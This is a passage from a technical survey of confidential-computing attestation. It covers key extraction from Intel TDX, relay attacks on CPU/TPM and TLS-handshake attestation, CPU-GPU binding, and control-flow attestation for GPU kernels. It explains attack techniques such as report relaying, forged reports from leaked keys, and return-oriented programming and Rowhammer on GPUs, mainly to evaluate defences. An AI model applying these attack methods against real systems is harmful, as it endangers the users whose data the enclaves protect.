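The usual remedy, a firmware update that also changes the signing key, does not work for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to how server processors encrypt memory, a method Intel chose to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change this hardware, so an attacker could extract a replacement key from the same machine. Refusing every affected processor would be effective but drastic, because honest data centres also use the models on Intel's list, which covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6.

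A verifier can also make a leak worse by checking reports carelessly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that the security firm carried out before WhatsApp launched a service for summarising messages on AMD CPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Two of its 28 findings concern stolen keys:

- The server's report contained no value chosen by the client. An attacker who broke into one CVM once could copy its report and connection keys, then impersonate the service indefinitely from anywhere. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed this by including a random number from each connection in the report.
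- The client believed the firmware's own statement of its security version. An attacker with a key from old, vulnerable firmware could simply claim a newer version. The client now reads the version from the certificate that AMD signed for the key, which the attacker cannot change.

The first fix stops an old report from working again, but not an attacker who has the signing key and can produce new ones.

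### Lists of known machines

A verifier can also limit which processors it accepts. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) lists another finding from the audit, that the service's AMD reports were not tied to Meta's own machines. Meta responded by restricting which CPUs the service trusts and publishing the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs.

Google publishes a registry of its confidential hosts that use TDX. According to Flashbots, an Ethereum research company, each Intel processor has a unique number, the Platform Provisioning ID, which appears in the certificate for its provisioning key. A user can look up this number in the registry. An attacker who has extracted the key from a processor in a garage can forge every measurement in the report, but can't change the number in the certificate without breaking Intel's signature. The registry does not list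 that processor's number, so the user rejects the report.

Before this registry existed, the Ritual employee pointed out that anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it at home and get a TDX report that looked exactly like one from Google. The check works only for Google's machines. Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* also has customers check that a report belongs to a particular virtual machine instance.

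Intel has proposed a format, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), that any hosting company could use. The owner of a machine, or someone acting for the owner, signs a statement that names the owner and contains the machine's Platform Instance Identity. If this identity matches the one in the CPU's evidence, the verifier adds the owner's name to its results. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an IETF draft from July, sets out the format. Intel has since begun to release tools for it, and *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel), a post on the company's forum, announced a first program, which extracts the identities.

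An endorsement can remain valid after the facts it describes have changed. The draft provides no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool gives each one a lifetime of five years unless the issuer chooses otherwise. With that default, a server removed from the data centre one year after its endorsement could pass the check at its new location for four more years. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity and makes its old endorsements useless, but a thief would not perform one. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes for this reason.

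The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, takes a third approach by maintaining a shared database of hardware it has verified. People inspect each machine and confirm that a given provider controls it. This process is slow but does not require the provider's signature. The Ritual employee found that the alliance had not yet deployed its planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring.

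These lists exclude keys from unlisted machines, but they don't help if an insider extracts a key from a listed server, or show what software the host is running.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, proposed a way to obtain evidence of a machine's location each time it attests. The design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), comes mainly from Flashbots and is separate from the alliance's database. It combines the CPU's report with evidence from the server's trusted platform module (TPM). Intel vouches for the CPU, and the cloud provider vouches for the TPM by issuing its certificate.

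DCEA assumes that an attacker controls the host's operating system, the hypervisor and all messages, but cannot touch the hardware. It relies on the provider to guard its buildings, to certify only TPMs in its own servers, and to clear a server's keys before removing the server. The last requirement excludes, by assumption, the problem that removed machines pose for POE. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider that attacked its own hardware would lose more in reputation than it could gain.

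#### The relay attack

Suppose a company promises to run its service at a cloud provider, but runs the virtual machine on a server in its own office, where it can attack the memory. It also rents a server from the provider. When a user sends a nonce, the office server returns a valid CPU report. The company forwards the same nonce to the rented server and returns the signed answer from that server's TPM. A verifier that checks each signature and nonce separately accepts both.

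The two boot records may not reveal the trick either. The CPU and the TPM both record hashes of the virtual machine's firmware and operating system, but these depend only on the software. Two servers with the same versions produce the same values. DCEA therefore ties the keys together as well:

1. The rented or managed server starts with Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, which records hashes of the hypervisor and other host software in two of the TPM's registers, numbers 17 and 18.
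2. The host runs a virtual TPM, a program that acts as a TPM for one virtual machine. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while registers 17 and 18 contain approved values. The physical TPM signs a digest of the key's public half.
3. The virtual machine puts a hash of that public key into its CPU report.
4. The verifier checks the nonce, both reports and their certificates. It confirms that the hash in the CPU report matches the key that signed the TPM evidence, and that the two boot records agree.

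If the company pairs its office machine's report with evidence signed by another virtual TPM, the hash does not match. It could instead forward all of the office machine's TPM requests to the rented server, so that the virtual machine adopts the remote key. Something on the rented server would then have to answer requests from outside. If the company changes the host software to allow this, the values in registers 17 and 18 change and the key stops working.

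The defence depends on the approved host software never signing for a virtual machine elsewhere. Somebody has to verify this in the code, so Rezabek and colleagues say that the hypervisor and firmware should be open source. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also add time limits on the answers, because relaying a request to a distant machine takes longer.

Rezabek and colleagues list six attacks in all, and count fewer of them when the cloud provider itself runs the host software:

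| Attack by the host | Main defence | Counted when the provider runs the host |
|---|---|---|
| Relays TPM requests to a genuine server elsewhere | The key works only with approved host software | No |
| Forges the TPM evidence | The attacker has no certified key | Yes |
| Combines reports with different boot records | Comparison of the records | Yes |
| Changes messages on their way | Signatures | No |
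| Substitutes another key or certificate | Hash in the CPU report, provider's certificate | No |
| Runs an altered virtual TPM | The altered program loses its key | No |

For the provider-run case, the paper treats the provider's software as hostile in one passage but as trusted in its summary of attacks. In practice, the user has to trust the provider more in this case, because the provider controls the virtual TPM and issues the certificates.

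#### What the proof covers

The team gives a formal proof in the universal composability framework, a method for showing that a protocol stays secure when it runs alongside others. The proof compares DCEA with an imaginary TEE that always reports truthfully whether it is in the cloud. A simulator, an algorithm that knows only what the imaginary TEE reveals, has to reproduce everything an attacker would see in the real protocol. If no observer can tell the two apart, the real protocol is as secure as the imaginary TEE. The theorem is that when the verifier accepts, the virtual machine and the TPM evidence come from the same physical machine.

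The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, but TEE.fail produced such forgeries. An attacker with a leaked Intel key doesn't need a virtual machine and can write any boot record and any key hash into the CPU report. The attacker would still need to get a certified TPM to sign the user's nonce, a step the theorem does not address. Checking the processor's number against the provider's list would catch this attacker if the key came from a machine outside the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues likewise regard ownership endorsements as complementary to DCEA, which adds evidence about the host's software.

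#### What it costs

The team built a prototype with TDX on Google Cloud and timed each operation 500 times. It reports a total of roughly 0.6 seconds, which matches the figures for a managed virtual machine but not those for a server that the customer controls:

| Operation | Managed virtual machine | Bare-metal server with a physical TPM |
|---|---|---|
| TPM evidence | 0.3 s | 0.55 s |
| CPU report | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
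| Comparison of boot records | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Sum | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

The bare-metal CPU figure comes from a local machine, and the comparison figure comes from a similar task, reconstructing a TPM's event log. Running the first two operations in parallel would cut the totals to about 0.5 and 1.3 seconds. Either delay is small for a check at the start of a session, and the team considers it feasible to repeat the check regularly.

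Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud providers that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google supported both ways of running DCEA. The method does not yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that record software loaded after launch. No commercial hardware existed for Arm's equivalent.

DCEA also does not cover accelerators. Its result is evidence of where the virtual machine runs, but a GPU report could still come from another computer unless the verifier can link it to the CPU's evidence. New standard formats for joining the two are meant to provide that link.

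## 2025 to 2026: Tying CPU, GPU and connection together

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report can come from two different machines, as TEE.fail showed with a borrowed GPU report. A user who holds both still needs to know that the attested GPU serves the attested virtual machine, and that the user's encrypted connection ends inside that virtual machine. If either is false, an attacker may be able to read the user's data even though every signature is valid.

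A binding is a cryptographic link between two pieces of evidence, or between evidence and a connection. In current systems, the bindings start from the CPU's report, which identifies the software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and, in one field, the key for the user's connection. The CVM's software checks the GPU and holds the keys to it. Anyone who steals the CPU's signing key can therefore forge the whole chain of bindings.

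### How the CPU's report covers the driver and the job

The CPU's report can cover two things that the GPU's report leaves out, the driver in the CVM and the job. In Intel's TDX, these fields matter most:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | The TDX module, the Intel software that isolates CVMs |
| MRTD | The CVM's initial contents, normally its firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Whatever the CVM's software adds during and after start-up |
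| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software in the CVM chooses |

The four RTMRs, or runtime registers, work like a TPM's registers. For example, suppose a register starts at 0 and follows the invented rule from record 9, new value = (3 × old value + measurement) modulo 33. The CVM's start-up software records measurements of 4 for the operating system's kernel, 6 for the GPU driver, and 11 for the model server's container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The register goes from 0 to 4, then to 18, then to 65 modulo 33, which is 32, and the CPU signs this final value.

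The user also receives a log with the entries 4, 6 and 11. The log needs no signature, because the user can recompute 32 from it. The user then compares each entry with a reference value. If someone had installed a modified driver with the measurement 7, the register would have gone from 4 to 19 and then to 68, which reduces to 2. Sending the old log would not hide the change, because that log still yields 32 and the CPU would have signed 2.

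So the user learns which driver checked the GPU, and the 11 identifies the program that sends the GPU its work. A service's name is not enough to identify that program. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that a modified service can keep its old name but cannot reproduce the approved measurements of the original image, start-up settings and log.

This works only if the measurements cover the driver and the container. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), from the security company CENSUS, names two Linux features that can extend the measurements to the driver. IMA measures files as the system opens them. dm-verity checks each disk block against a tree of hashes, whose root hash can be stored in a measured part of the start-up settings. Model weights usually sit in a separate file, so the measured server has to check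 that file's hash before it loads the model.

Another approach is to measure the rule for admitting containers instead of each container. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a design for Kubernetes, the widely used system for running containers on many machines. The operator's control software may request any container, but a program inside each attested CVM refuses those whose hashes are not on a signed list. The operator can then update a container without changing the CVM's measurement, but the user has to trust whoever signs the list. The rule can also fail to block a container that it should. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems, which makes a product of this kind called Contrast, disclosed that the policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted container image. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026)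 gives the flaw a severity of 9.0 to 10 out of 10.

### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried to build the complete chain on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's service for checking both chips together did not yet work there, so the team joined the two proofs by hand. It wrote a client and a server, and ran the server inside the CVM:

1. The client sends a nonce. The server creates a new key pair and a certificate that contains the nonce.
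2. The server obtains a CPU report with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in REPORTDATA. It returns the report and the certificate.
3. The client checks the report's signature back to Intel, compares the measurements with expected values, and checks the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
5. Over this connection, the client asks for the GPU's attestation. The server picks another nonce, confirms that the GPU is ready, in confidential mode and not in developer mode, and returns a token with the results.
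6. The client validates the token with Nvidia's remote service, applies its own policy, and uploads its work over the same connection.

In step 5 the server picks the nonce, so the client cannot tell from the token alone whether the GPU's response is new or which GPU produced it. The client relies on the server's code for that, which is reasonable if step 3 covered that code and the driver. The client's program arrives only in step 6, after both reports. The client does not need a measurement of the program because it sent the program through a connection that ends in the attested CVM, but a patient whose records the program later processes would need one.

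The signatures and certificates for both chips were valid. The team also tested whether an outsider can work out the expected measurements in advance. Starting from a public Ubuntu image, it predicted RTMR1 exactly. It could reproduce MRTD with a tool from Google. It also used published source code to rebuild the enclave that signs Intel's reports, and got the same hash as Intel's version.

The chain fell short mainly in what the matching hashes meant:

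- Google does not publish the source code of the CVM's firmware. A matching MRTD shows that the firmware is Google's, but an outsider cannot inspect what it does.
- CENSUS found no way to rebuild the TDX module from source, so a user has to accept the value of MRSEAM as given. The field for the module's signer was empty, which Intel said is normal when Intel is the signer.
- The team did not precompute RTMR0, and the later registers stayed at zero. That is normal for the way it started the system, but a register at zero records no containers.
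- Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's signing key, so it could in principle sign a false report. CENSUS considers this unlikely.

CENSUS also warns against relying on the verdict of Intel's checking service without comparing it with the original report. During the tests, the team found a bug, which it describes as non-malicious and reported to Intel. A GPU driver newer than the one specified in the deployment guide also crashed the CVM, and the team could not divide the H100 into isolated parts for several customers.

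### One result for several chips

Composite attestation replaces this manual work with one result that combines the evidence of several components. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, now offers it for TDX with Nvidia's H100 and B200. According to Intel (2026), software in the CVM collects the CPU's report and the reports of up to eight GPUs and sends them to the service. The service checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's remote service. Intel's service then verifies the certificate on Nvidia's response, places the response inside its own token and signs the token.

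The customer gets one signature to check and one place to apply a policy, but depends on two services being available. Intel issues no token if Nvidia's service fails, and the nonce may expire if Nvidia's service is slow. Intel can also run Nvidia's checks on a local verifier, which reduces but does not remove the dependence on Nvidia's servers.

Putting the CPU's and GPU's reports in one token does not bind them to each other. The software collects them independently, and even a shared nonce would not rule out a report from some other GPU. A customer's policy therefore has to check the CPU measurements that cover the collecting software and the driver, as the CENSUS client did in step 3.

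Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, propose a common format for such results in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The format covers TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The document is an individual proposal to the IETF, and its May version was due to expire on 22 November 2026.

Under the proposal, a relying party should release secrets only if the verifier has established that every component is trusted and bound to the others. The optional field *ear_all_submods_bound* records whether the components are provably bound, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". Kostal and colleagues define what the field means but not how a verifier should determine its value, so two verifiers could write "true" on different grounds.

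Their sample token also shows how much a summary can hide. The token is an illustration, and its details may be arbitrary:

| Part | Verdict | Details below the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Affirming, all parts bound | |
| CPU | Affirming | Security updates out of date, two Intel advisories apply |
| CVM | Affirming | Secure boot on, but enforcement of code signing off |
| GPU | Affirming | No reference value found for the fuses or for one group of firmware |

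A hospital that read only the first row would send its key to a machine with known weaknesses. The format does include the details. It also includes the processor's platform identity, which a verifier could compare with the kind of ownership endorsement Intel has proposed.

Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of devices stays fixed after the CVM starts. The token describes the system only at the moment of collection, so it would no longer match if an operator plugged in another GPU. The system must therefore block such additions. They also assume that GPUs share no confidential data with each other over direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink.

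The second assumption excludes the main way of running large models. CENSUS noted in 2025 that the H100's driver did not yet support protected transfers between GPUs. Blackwell systems do support them. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters across B200s in one CVM, with all NVLink traffic encrypted. The model ran about 1.5% slower than normal on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. The slowdown grows with the share of time that the GPUs spend exchanging data, and this exchange accounts for the whole slowdown in training.

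The user of such a system needs good reports from all eight GPUs and also needs to know that each encrypted link ends at one of them. Otherwise, parts of the model could be sent to a ninth GPU that nobody has checked. Intel's composite result contains an overall verdict and a set of claims for each GPU, but the user has to infer the state of the links from the software that set them up.

### Trusted device I/O

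On the H100, data for the GPU passes through a shared buffer, often called a bounce buffer. TDISP, the standard for connecting devices to CVMs, removes the need for this buffer by letting the CPU give a device direct access to the CVM's private memory after a series of checks. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

A trusted component on the CPU's side carries out most of the steps. On Intel machines this is the TDX module, and on AMD machines it is firmware on a separate security processor:

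1. The trusted component opens an SPDM session with the device and collects its certificates and measurements.
2. It uses the session to set up keys for encrypting the PCIe link. Hardware at both ends then encrypts and authenticates the traffic.
3. It tells the device to lock its configuration. The device returns a report of the locked settings, including the address ranges through which the CVM will control it.
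4. Software in the CVM examines the certificates, measurements and settings, possibly with the help of a remote verifier, and accepts or rejects the device.
5. If the CVM accepts, the device starts, and the CPU lets it read and write the parts of private memory that the CVM has opened to it.

The hypervisor still decides which device to offer. If it later changes a locked setting, the device enters an error state and stops handling the CVM's secrets. A device inserted into the wiring, the attack HIX left out of scope, does not have the link's keys.

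The CPU side enforces the lock, the encryption and the memory access, but the CVM determines whether the GPU's firmware is acceptable. A CVM with a lax rule could accept a genuine GPU with outdated firmware, so a remote user still has to check the CVM's measurements to learn which rule it applied.

Deployment lags behind the standard. CENSUS's H100 system and the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 both used bounce buffers. Kostal and colleagues include a field that gives a relying party the purpose of a GPU's result. TDISP is one possible mode, but the GPU in their sample token uses a bounce buffer.

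### Attestation inside a TLS handshake

The remaining link is the user's own connection, which normally uses TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects websites. Its opening exchange, the handshake, works like this:

1. The client sends a random number and a Diffie-Hellman share, g^x.
2. The server replies with its own random number and share, g^y. Both sides compute g^(xy) and derive temporary keys for the rest of the handshake.
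3. The server sends its certificate and signs a hash of the messages so far with the matching private key.
4. Both sides derive the application keys, which protect the user's data.

The server can include its attestation report in step 3. The question is what the report has to contain so that an attacker cannot take it from one connection and use it in another. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven candidates with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks:

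| Method | What the report contains | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from TLS | Meta's AI service |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | |
| 3 | The early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | Nonce and early exporter | |
| 6 | Nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
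| 7 | Nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

The security goal is that if a client accepts a report in a connection with the secret s, and the server issued that report in a connection with the secret t, then s and t are equal. The team tested this for three secrets: g^(xy) (level 1), the client's handshake key (level 2) and the client's application key (level 3). Level 3 matters most because that key encrypts the user's data. All seven methods were vulnerable to relay attacks.

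#### A relay with small numbers

Suppose the server uses method 6 and an attacker has stolen the private key that matches the server's certificate. Let g = 5 and p = 23. The client's secret number is 3, so its share is 5³ mod 23 = 10. The server's secret number is 7 and its share is 17. The attacker's secret number is 9 and its share is 11.

1. The client sends the nonce 5 and the share 10. The attacker intercepts them, opens a separate connection to the genuine server, and sends the nonce 5 with the share 11.
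2. The genuine server returns a CPU report that contains the nonce 5 and its public key.
3. The attacker passes this report and the server's certificate to the client, together with the share 11, and signs the client's handshake with the stolen key.
4. The client finds the right nonce, the right public key and valid signatures. It computes 11³ mod 23 = 20. The attacker computes 10⁹ mod 23 = 20 as well, and can read everything the client sends.

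Meanwhile, the genuine server shares the secret 11⁷ mod 23 = 7 with the attacker. Nothing in the report depends on 20 or 7, so the client cannot notice the difference. With method 1 or 2, the attacker does not need the server's key as long as the client accepts the attacker's certificate. Meta's fix for the replay problem that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's service was of this type, so an attacker can still forward the client's random number to a genuine server.

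The finding's severity for methods 4 and 6 depends on how likely the key is to leak. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a design that proves which organisation owns a machine, treats a server certificate in the report as a robust binding. That is true while the private key stays inside the CVM. Sardar and colleagues reply that a key can leak through a software bug, careless provisioning or poor random numbers. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this broke an attested connection.

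The team informed a first vendor of the finding in October 2025, and the public vulnerability record followed in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI acknowledges in *TLS and TEEs* that its product is affected. The earlier IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026, and in September Privasys moved its software to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues wrote that month that Contrast and Meta's service remained vulnerable.

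#### The proposed repair and the reply

Sardar and colleagues propose adding a value derived from the connection's shared secret to the report, and changing the message that carries the server's signature. In the example, the genuine server's report would then depend on 7, but the client would expect one that depends on 20, so the relay would fail. The proposal reaches level 2, but they doubt that attestation during the handshake can reach level 3 on its own. They recommend attesting after the handshake, once the application keys exist.

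The IETF's *Application Layer Attestation* (2026) describes one way to attest after a connection opens, in which the attester sends its evidence inside a further certificate message. An application can already use the connection at that point, and according to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, the engineer Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this until attestation has succeeded. If attestation happens during the handshake, a failed check stops the connection from opening.

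Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, defend the handshake approach with a different value. In outline, the report contains

binder = F(F(hash of both sides' opening messages), hash of the server's public key)

where F is a one-way function. The opening messages contain both random numbers and both Diffie-Hellman shares. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this value is unique to each connection, because each side contributes new random material, and that it therefore resists relay as well as a value taken after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that the binder contains no shared secret.

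In the small example, the reply holds even if the attacker has stolen the signing key. The client's opening messages contain the shares 10 and 11, and the genuine server's contain 11 and 17, so the binders differ and the client rejects the report. If the attacker forwards the real shares 10 and 17 unchanged, the binders match, but client and server then share the secret 14, which the attacker cannot compute without one of the private values, 3 or 7.

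The defence assumes that protected software computes the binder from its own connection. If the TLS software runs outside the TEE, a hostile host can conduct the handshake and have the TEE sign the resulting value. Sheffer and colleagues say the TEE must check that the public key in the binder matches the private key it holds, but they concede that this does not secure TLS software outside the TEE. If a CVM runs the whole TLS stack, the CPU's measurements can show that the right software computes the binder.

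The dispute remains open. The seven methods in the formal analysis do not include this binder, and Sheffer and colleagues write that their design still needs formal validation. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) similarly binds the report to a hash of the server's share, which is 17 in the example. A program in the CVM observes which local connection sent that share, so the operator does not need to modify the TLS library.

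None of these methods helps if an attacker can read the server's secret number, 7, from the CVM's memory. Attestation during the handshake also doesn't cover what happens later in a long connection. TLS has no standard way for a server to authenticate itself again. As a temporary solution, Sheffer and colleagues suggest that the client open a new connection whenever it wants new evidence.

### Releasing the secret

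Once the checks succeed, the relying party releases its secret, usually a decryption key. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a server outside the untrusted machine, called a key broker, releases the key to an encrypted model. Asad and colleagues add that the broker's response should never pass through places the operator can read, such as Kubernetes' store for passwords and keys.

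The broker can avoid the TLS dispute by encrypting the secret to a public key that the signed evidence covers, as an SGX customer does. Kostal and colleagues include a field for temporary keys used to deliver secrets this way. This method protects the model's key but not the questions that users later send over an ordinary TLS connection, and it fails if the matching private key leaks.

CENSUS compared getting a CVM's disk encryption key from a broker with having the CVM generate the key and seal it with a virtual TPM. The virtual TPM returns the key only if the CVM starts with the same measurements again. This needs no network connection, but if someone compromises the CVM, no outsider can cut off its access to the disk. A broker can refuse the key at the next start, but a CVM that cannot reach the broker cannot open its disk. Neither method can take back a key that a running CVM already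 has in memory.

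## 2026: Attesting what a GPU program does while it runs

A virtual machine that holds a key can still misuse it. The reports and bindings described so far cover software as the machine loaded it, so the measurements stay the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in that software. Control-flow attestation covers part of this gap by recording the path a running program takes through its code, so that a verifier can compare it with the paths the program allows.

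### How intact GPU code goes wrong

When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the function ends. If an attacker causes a buffer overflow, in which the program writes more data than it reserved space for, the extra data can overwrite that address and send the processor to a place the attacker chose.

Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that return-oriented programming works on newer Nvidia GPUs, although earlier researchers had concluded that it would hardly work on a GPU. In this technique, an attacker chains short pieces of code already on the GPU into a new program, so the original program's hash doesn't change. The attack is possible because return addresses sit in memory that a buffer overflow can reach. One thread can even reach another thread's private memory. Every CUDA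 program brings parts of Nvidia's driver library onto the GPU, and that code contains suitable pieces.

The GPUs also let programs write to code pages and execute data pages, so an attacker could add new code too. Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, judged that GPUs' basic protections are weaker than those on CPUs. The problem extends beyond GPUs. Tegge, Fang and Jones (2026), in *PIMROP*, reused existing code in the same way on a simulated chip that computes inside memory modules.

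Loaded code can also change without any bug in the program. Rowhammer attacks flip bits in a memory row by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a Rowhammer attack that altered page tables on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6 memory, which gave the attackers access to all GPU memory and let them tamper with code unnoticed.

Another weakness is on the CPU, where a program chooses which kernel to start and with how many threads. An attacker who corrupts that choice can start a genuine but wrong kernel, and the GPU will run it as its developer intended.

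### Control-flow attestation on a CPU

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation for small embedded devices. The verifier first analyses the program and draws its control-flow graph. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions with no jump until its end, and each edge is a jump that the program allows. The exchange then works like this:

1. The verifier names the program to run and sends a nonce.
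2. While the program runs, protected code on the device updates a hash at every jump. The new value depends on the old value and on the block the program is leaving.
3. The device signs the final value together with the nonce.
4. The verifier compares the value with those it computed in advance for the allowed paths.

Suppose block 5 checks a password, block 2 shows an ordinary user's screen and block 7 runs an administrator's functions. The hash starts at 0, and each block updates it by an invented rule: new value = (3 × old value + block number) modulo 33. An ordinary login gives 5 and then 17. An administrator's login gives 5 and then 22. If an attacker overwrites a return address in block 2 and jumps to block 7, the value becomes 3 × 17 + 7 = 58, or 25 modulo 33, which matches no allowed path.

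The attacker could instead alter the variable that records whether the password was right. The program would then take the administrator's path and produce 22, an allowed value. A verifier who knows that no administrator logged in can still detect this attack. But the verifier cannot detect an attack that changes only the data a block reads, such as one that makes it send a secret key instead of a public file. Abera and colleagues exclude such attacks.

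Loops make the method harder to use because the final value changes with the number of repetitions. C-FLAT treats a loop as a small program of its own and hashes its passes separately. Its developers tested it on a syringe pump's control program of about 13,000 instructions and did not intend it for programs of arbitrary complexity.

Control-flow integrity is a related defence that checks each jump on the device and blocks forbidden ones. Control-flow attestation instead leaves a verifier, which can be on another machine, to decide whether the jumps were allowed.

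### WarpGuard: one record for up to 32 threads

In July 2026, researchers mainly at Nvidia published *WarpGuard*, the first control-flow attestation for programs that run on a CPU and a GPU together. Their example is a robot whose CPU program picks an AI model, runs it on the GPU and moves the robot according to the result. A separate safety monitor acts as the verifier and can stop the robot. The team distinguishes five kinds of attack:

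| What the attacker does | What should reveal it | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts the CPU program | The CPU program's path | Collected the path but did not check it |
| Diverts a kernel on the GPU | The kernel's path | One attack, which the verifier detected |
| Alters a kernel before the GPU loads it | The kernel's hash | Argued only |
| Starts a different genuine kernel | The rule for that launch site | Argued only |
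| Starts the right kernel with the wrong dimensions | The rule for that launch site | Argued only |

A GPU may run thousands of threads at once, and recording each one's path would overwhelm its memory. But Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, that normally execute the same instruction together, so one record per warp can describe all 32 threads.

Threads in a warp can also take different sides of a branch, and the hardware then runs the two subgroups in turn. The lowest-numbered active thread in each subgroup writes a record. If threads 0 to 19 take one side and threads 20 to 31 the other, threads 0 and 20 write the records. Each record takes 16 bytes and identifies the block and warp, with a 32-bit mask showing which threads were active.

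The verifier checks that the graph allows each step in these records. The team rejected C-FLAT's single hash because computing it on the GPU slowed the kernels too much. A single hash would also not show where a violation happened, and the verifier often cannot compute which hashes to allow for arbitrary inputs.

The published rules leave some room for an attacker:

- The verifier accepts the first record of a newly separated subgroup without checking the step that led to it. If an attacker diverted only a few threads to another block of the same kernel, the warp would split and the decisive jump might escape the check.
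- A function may return to any place that calls it, so the verifier would miss a return to the wrong caller.
- The GPU keeps its records in its own memory until it passes them to the CPU in batches. An attacker who controls a kernel could alter them first. Smaller batches shorten the opportunity but do not remove it.

### Which kernel each launch site may start

Before every launch, a trusted program called the prover hashes the kernel and all the functions it can call. The team defines this hash as covering the position and operation code of each instruction, but their security analysis assumes that it covers every byte. Under the narrower definition, an attacker could make a kernel add 10 instead of 1 without changing the hash. The prototype also uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit function that is not designed to resist deliberate collisions. A product would need a cryptographic hash of the complete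 code.

The prover also records which instruction in the CPU program launched the kernel, how many thread blocks it launched with, and how many threads were in each. The verifier's rule for each launch site lists the permitted kernels and dimensions. The dimensions matter because a kernel often uses them to work out which data each thread should process, so a false value can change the result even if every thread follows an allowed path.

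These rules join the CPU program's graph and the kernels' graphs into one. When the CPU program's path reaches a launch site, the rule leads to the permitted kernel's graph, and a counter links that launch to the records the kernel produces.

The rule can't distinguish between kernels started from the same launch site. If one instruction in the robot's program starts either the obstacle detector or the navigation model, its rule has to permit both, so an attacker who swaps them will pass the check. A framework that starts every kernel through one shared function would have the same problem with all its kernels.

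Ascend-CC checks the whole task queue, which fixes the order of the programs and protects against a hostile driver. WarpGuard instead trusts the driver and protects against a compromised application. The CPU program's graph, rather than WarpGuard's launch rules, determines the order of the programs. The graph can allow several sequences, which suits a robot that chooses models as it runs.

Ascend-CC also acts earlier, rejecting a wrong queue before it decrypts the model's weights. WarpGuard's verifier detects a wrong launch from a report, which is early enough if the robot waits for the check to finish before moving, but may be too late to stop a kernel from leaking secrets. Neither check covers the kernel's arguments, so a compromised CPU program could start the permitted kernel with the right dimensions on the wrong weights.

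### The tests on a Jetson Orin Nano

The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, made for robots and other devices. It adds the recording instructions to compiled programs as they load, so it also works with closed-source libraries.

For the security test, the team reproduced an attack by Guo and colleagues. A kernel calls a function that adds 1 to a buffer, and an overflow makes that function return into another that adds 10. Both functions belong to the same kernel, so every block in the trace was known. The verifier detected the attack because the graph has no edge from the end of one function to the other. A run without the attack passed, but two runs are too few to estimate how often the verifier would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The prototype prints the launches for a person to compare with the rules rather than checking them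 itself.

In three small test programs, the overhead fell when each block did more arithmetic, when kernels ran longer and when the program launched the same kernel more often. Most of the overhead came from the tools that insert the recording instructions. These tools slowed programs by up to about five times on the CPU side and five times on the GPU side, even when the code they added to the GPU did nothing.

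The team then ran SPECaccel 2023, a benchmark suite for servers, with its smallest workloads. Recording every block made programs 39.3 times slower on average, ranging from 2.4 to 128 times. The program that slowed most normally takes 0.56 seconds, but preparing its kernels took 63.7 seconds. The program that slowed least runs one kernel 1,000 times over 17.8 seconds, so that kernel had to be prepared only once. Another program produced 2.52 billion records, or about 40 gigabytes.

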